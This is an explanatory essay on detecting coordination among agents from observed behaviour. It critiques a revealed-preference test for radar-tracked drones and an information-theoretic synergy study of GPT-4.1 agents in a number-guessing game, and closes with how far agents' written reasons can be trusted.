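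The observer doesn't know the utilities. To test for coordination, a computer looks for numbers $u_t^i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t^i$ that satisfy

$$u_s^i - u_t^i \leq \lambda_t^i\, \alpha_t^\top(\beta_s^i - \beta_t^i)$$

for every drone $i$ and every pair of times $s$ and $t$. Here $u_t^i$ stands for the drone's utility at time $t$, and $\lambda_t^i$ for how much it would gain from being allowed a little more visibility. The inequalities are linear, so a linear program can check them quickly.

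For example, suppose that a drone chooses $(0.4, 0.1)$ when the settings are $(2, 1)$. Its visibility is 0.9, whereas $(0.1, 0.4)$ would have given 0.6, so the chosen manoeuvre must have the higher utility. When the settings change to $(1, 2)$, the drone switches to $(0.1, 0.4)$. Its visibility is again 0.9, and the other manoeuvre would again have given 0.6, which implies the opposite preference. No increasing utility can explain both choices, and the inequalities have no solution.

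If there is a solution, the observer can use it to construct a utility for each drone that explains all the recordings:

$$U^i(\beta) = \min_t \left[u_t^i + \lambda_t^i\, \alpha_t^\top(\beta - \beta_t^i)\right]$$

The observer can then use these utilities to predict how the drones will respond to new radar settings, although, as usual in IRL, the utilities are not unique. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) also note in their tutorial on the method, *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, that a single observation is useless for the test because some utilities can always explain it. The test is informative only when the radar's settings vary.

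### Passing the test without coordinating

Each inequality concerns one drone. If every drone had its own visibility allowance and maximised its own utility while ignoring the others, they would all pass the test. A positive result therefore does not show that the drones are coordinating.

Snow and Krishnamurthy state that passing is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum with the same weights throughout. An example with two drones shows that this is not quite right. The limit on total visibility in the example is 5, to keep the numbers simple.

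| Time | Radar settings | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Total visibility | Total if both had flown as at the other time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4 |

Each drone passes the test when considered alone. Drone 1's visibility is 1.5 at time 1, when its later manoeuvre would have raised it to 2.5, so that manoeuvre may have exceeded its visibility limit. The same is true of drone 2 at time 2. But the pair as a whole behaves like the drone that contradicted itself. At both times, the pair could have flown the other pattern with less total visibility, so no fixed weighted sum of increasing utilities can explain its choices.

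The recordings do fit a group whose priorities change, favouring drone 2 at time 1 and drone 1 at time 2. Such a group can be Pareto-efficient at every moment without pursuing one consistent goal. To test for a consistent goal, an observer could multiply each utility by its weight, then require $\lambda_t^i$ to be the same for all drones at each time. The drones in the table would fail this stricter test.

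Even the stricter test could not prove that the drones take one another into account. If they all have the same concave utility and equal allowances, each drone that maximises its own utility also helps maximise the sum. A swarm of identical agents may therefore produce the same recordings whether each agent pursues its own interest or all share a common goal. A hidden central controller that planned every manoeuvre could also produce them.

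Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that an observer could use the weights to identify which drones lead or have priority. But doubling a drone's utility and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so a large weight is little evidence of either unless the observer has another way to compare the drones' utilities.

### When the measurements are noisy

Radar measurements contain errors, so data from even a perfectly coordinated group may violate the inequalities slightly. Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest relaxation that would make the inequalities hold. They then simulate how large a violation the measurement errors alone could produce, and reject coordination only if the observed violation is improbably large. An observer can limit the chance of wrongly rejecting coordination to 5 per cent, for example, but the test does not limit the chance of wrongly accepting it.

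This choice matters because the default conclusion is that the group is coordinated. When measurements are noisier, an observer has to excuse larger violations, so an uncoordinated group can more easily pass as coordinated.

In simulations with three drones and ten radar settings, the coordinated group always got the highest possible score of 1. The comparison group, whose drones manoeuvred at random, got lower scores that rose with the noise. The simulations show that the test can distinguish coordination from random behaviour, but drones that each pursued their own goal would have been much harder to tell apart from a coordinated group.

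Noise also makes the reconstructed utilities less reliable, so Snow and Krishnamurthy developed a second procedure that looks for utilities that would still work reasonably well if the measurements had been somewhat different. They measured error as the distance between the efficient choices under the reconstructed utilities and those under the true ones. The new procedure reduced the average error from about 6.0 to 5.1 and the worst-case error from about 6.5 to 5.7. Neither procedure's error changed much as the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 3, which suggests that even the least noisy of these recordings contained little usable information about the utilities.

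### Coordination without a named goal

In a penalty kick, the striker and the goalkeeper each choose a side. Suppose that both choose at random and the striker scores only if they choose different sides. Knowing either choice alone tells an observer nothing about whether there will be a goal, but knowing both settles it. Information theorists call this synergy. They divide the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

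$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Unique}_1 + \text{Unique}_2 + \text{Redundant} + \text{Synergistic}$$

Each unique part comes from only one source, and the redundant part is available from either. In the penalty kick, all of the information (one bit) is synergistic.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used synergy to study groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so it helps if they respond differently from one another.

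One of Riedl's measures compares the predictive value of the group's error with that of the individual guesses:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the difference between the total and the target in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each separate guess. If the guesses contain the same information, the sum counts it more than once, so the score can miss synergy. A second measure therefore estimates the synergy between pairs of agents directly.

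Some of this pattern could arise without coordination, because every agent receives the same feedback about the total. Riedl repeated the analysis after shuffling the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses, and also with baselines without coordination. Riedl reports that these controls could not explain the results.

The main experiment used groups of ten agents based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. The agents played 200 games with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent also had a persona with its own occupation and personality, and 200 in which agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might do. Both measures indicated synergy under all three sets of instructions. But on the first measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual games were significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining hundreds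 of games, so an observer could not reliably use the measure to tell whether one particular group was coordinating.

Personas made the agents' contributions more distinct, and the instruction to think about others made them more distinct still. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost no information to those of the best pair. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the group's overall behaviour instead of forming complicated patterns among themselves.

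The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups that had more of both tended to do better. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs members who share an objective and contribute different things. The evidence that the instructions improved performance by increasing synergy was only marginal ($P = 0.053$).

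Synergy can't identify a group's goal, because it doesn't depend on what the members want. The striker and the goalkeeper have opposite aims, but their choices are completely synergistic. Riedl could relate the agents' behaviour to a goal because the game had a set goal, and the group's error measured its distance from that goal. An observer of a flock would have to decide whether to track its average heading, its spread or something else, and each choice involves a guess about what the flock is trying to do. Riedl also warns that synergy is not evidence of sophisticated thought, because it is a property of how parts relate to a whole and can arise in very simple systems.

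### What the agents write about their reasons

Language-model agents can leave written reasoning as well as actions. The reasoning may supply information missing from behavioural data, such as which options an agent rejected or what it expected the others to do. For example, the two hunters who always choose stag might write what they would do if a partner chose hare.

Agents' explanations of their own choices can also mislead. One of Riedl's agents justified its first guess by citing experience of herding cattle, which came from the persona in its prompt. It also wrote that starting near the middle would give the group the best chance, but this concern for the group may only reflect the game's instructions, which had already set a shared goal. An observer could check whether the agent started near the middle, but not whether it did so for the reason it gave.
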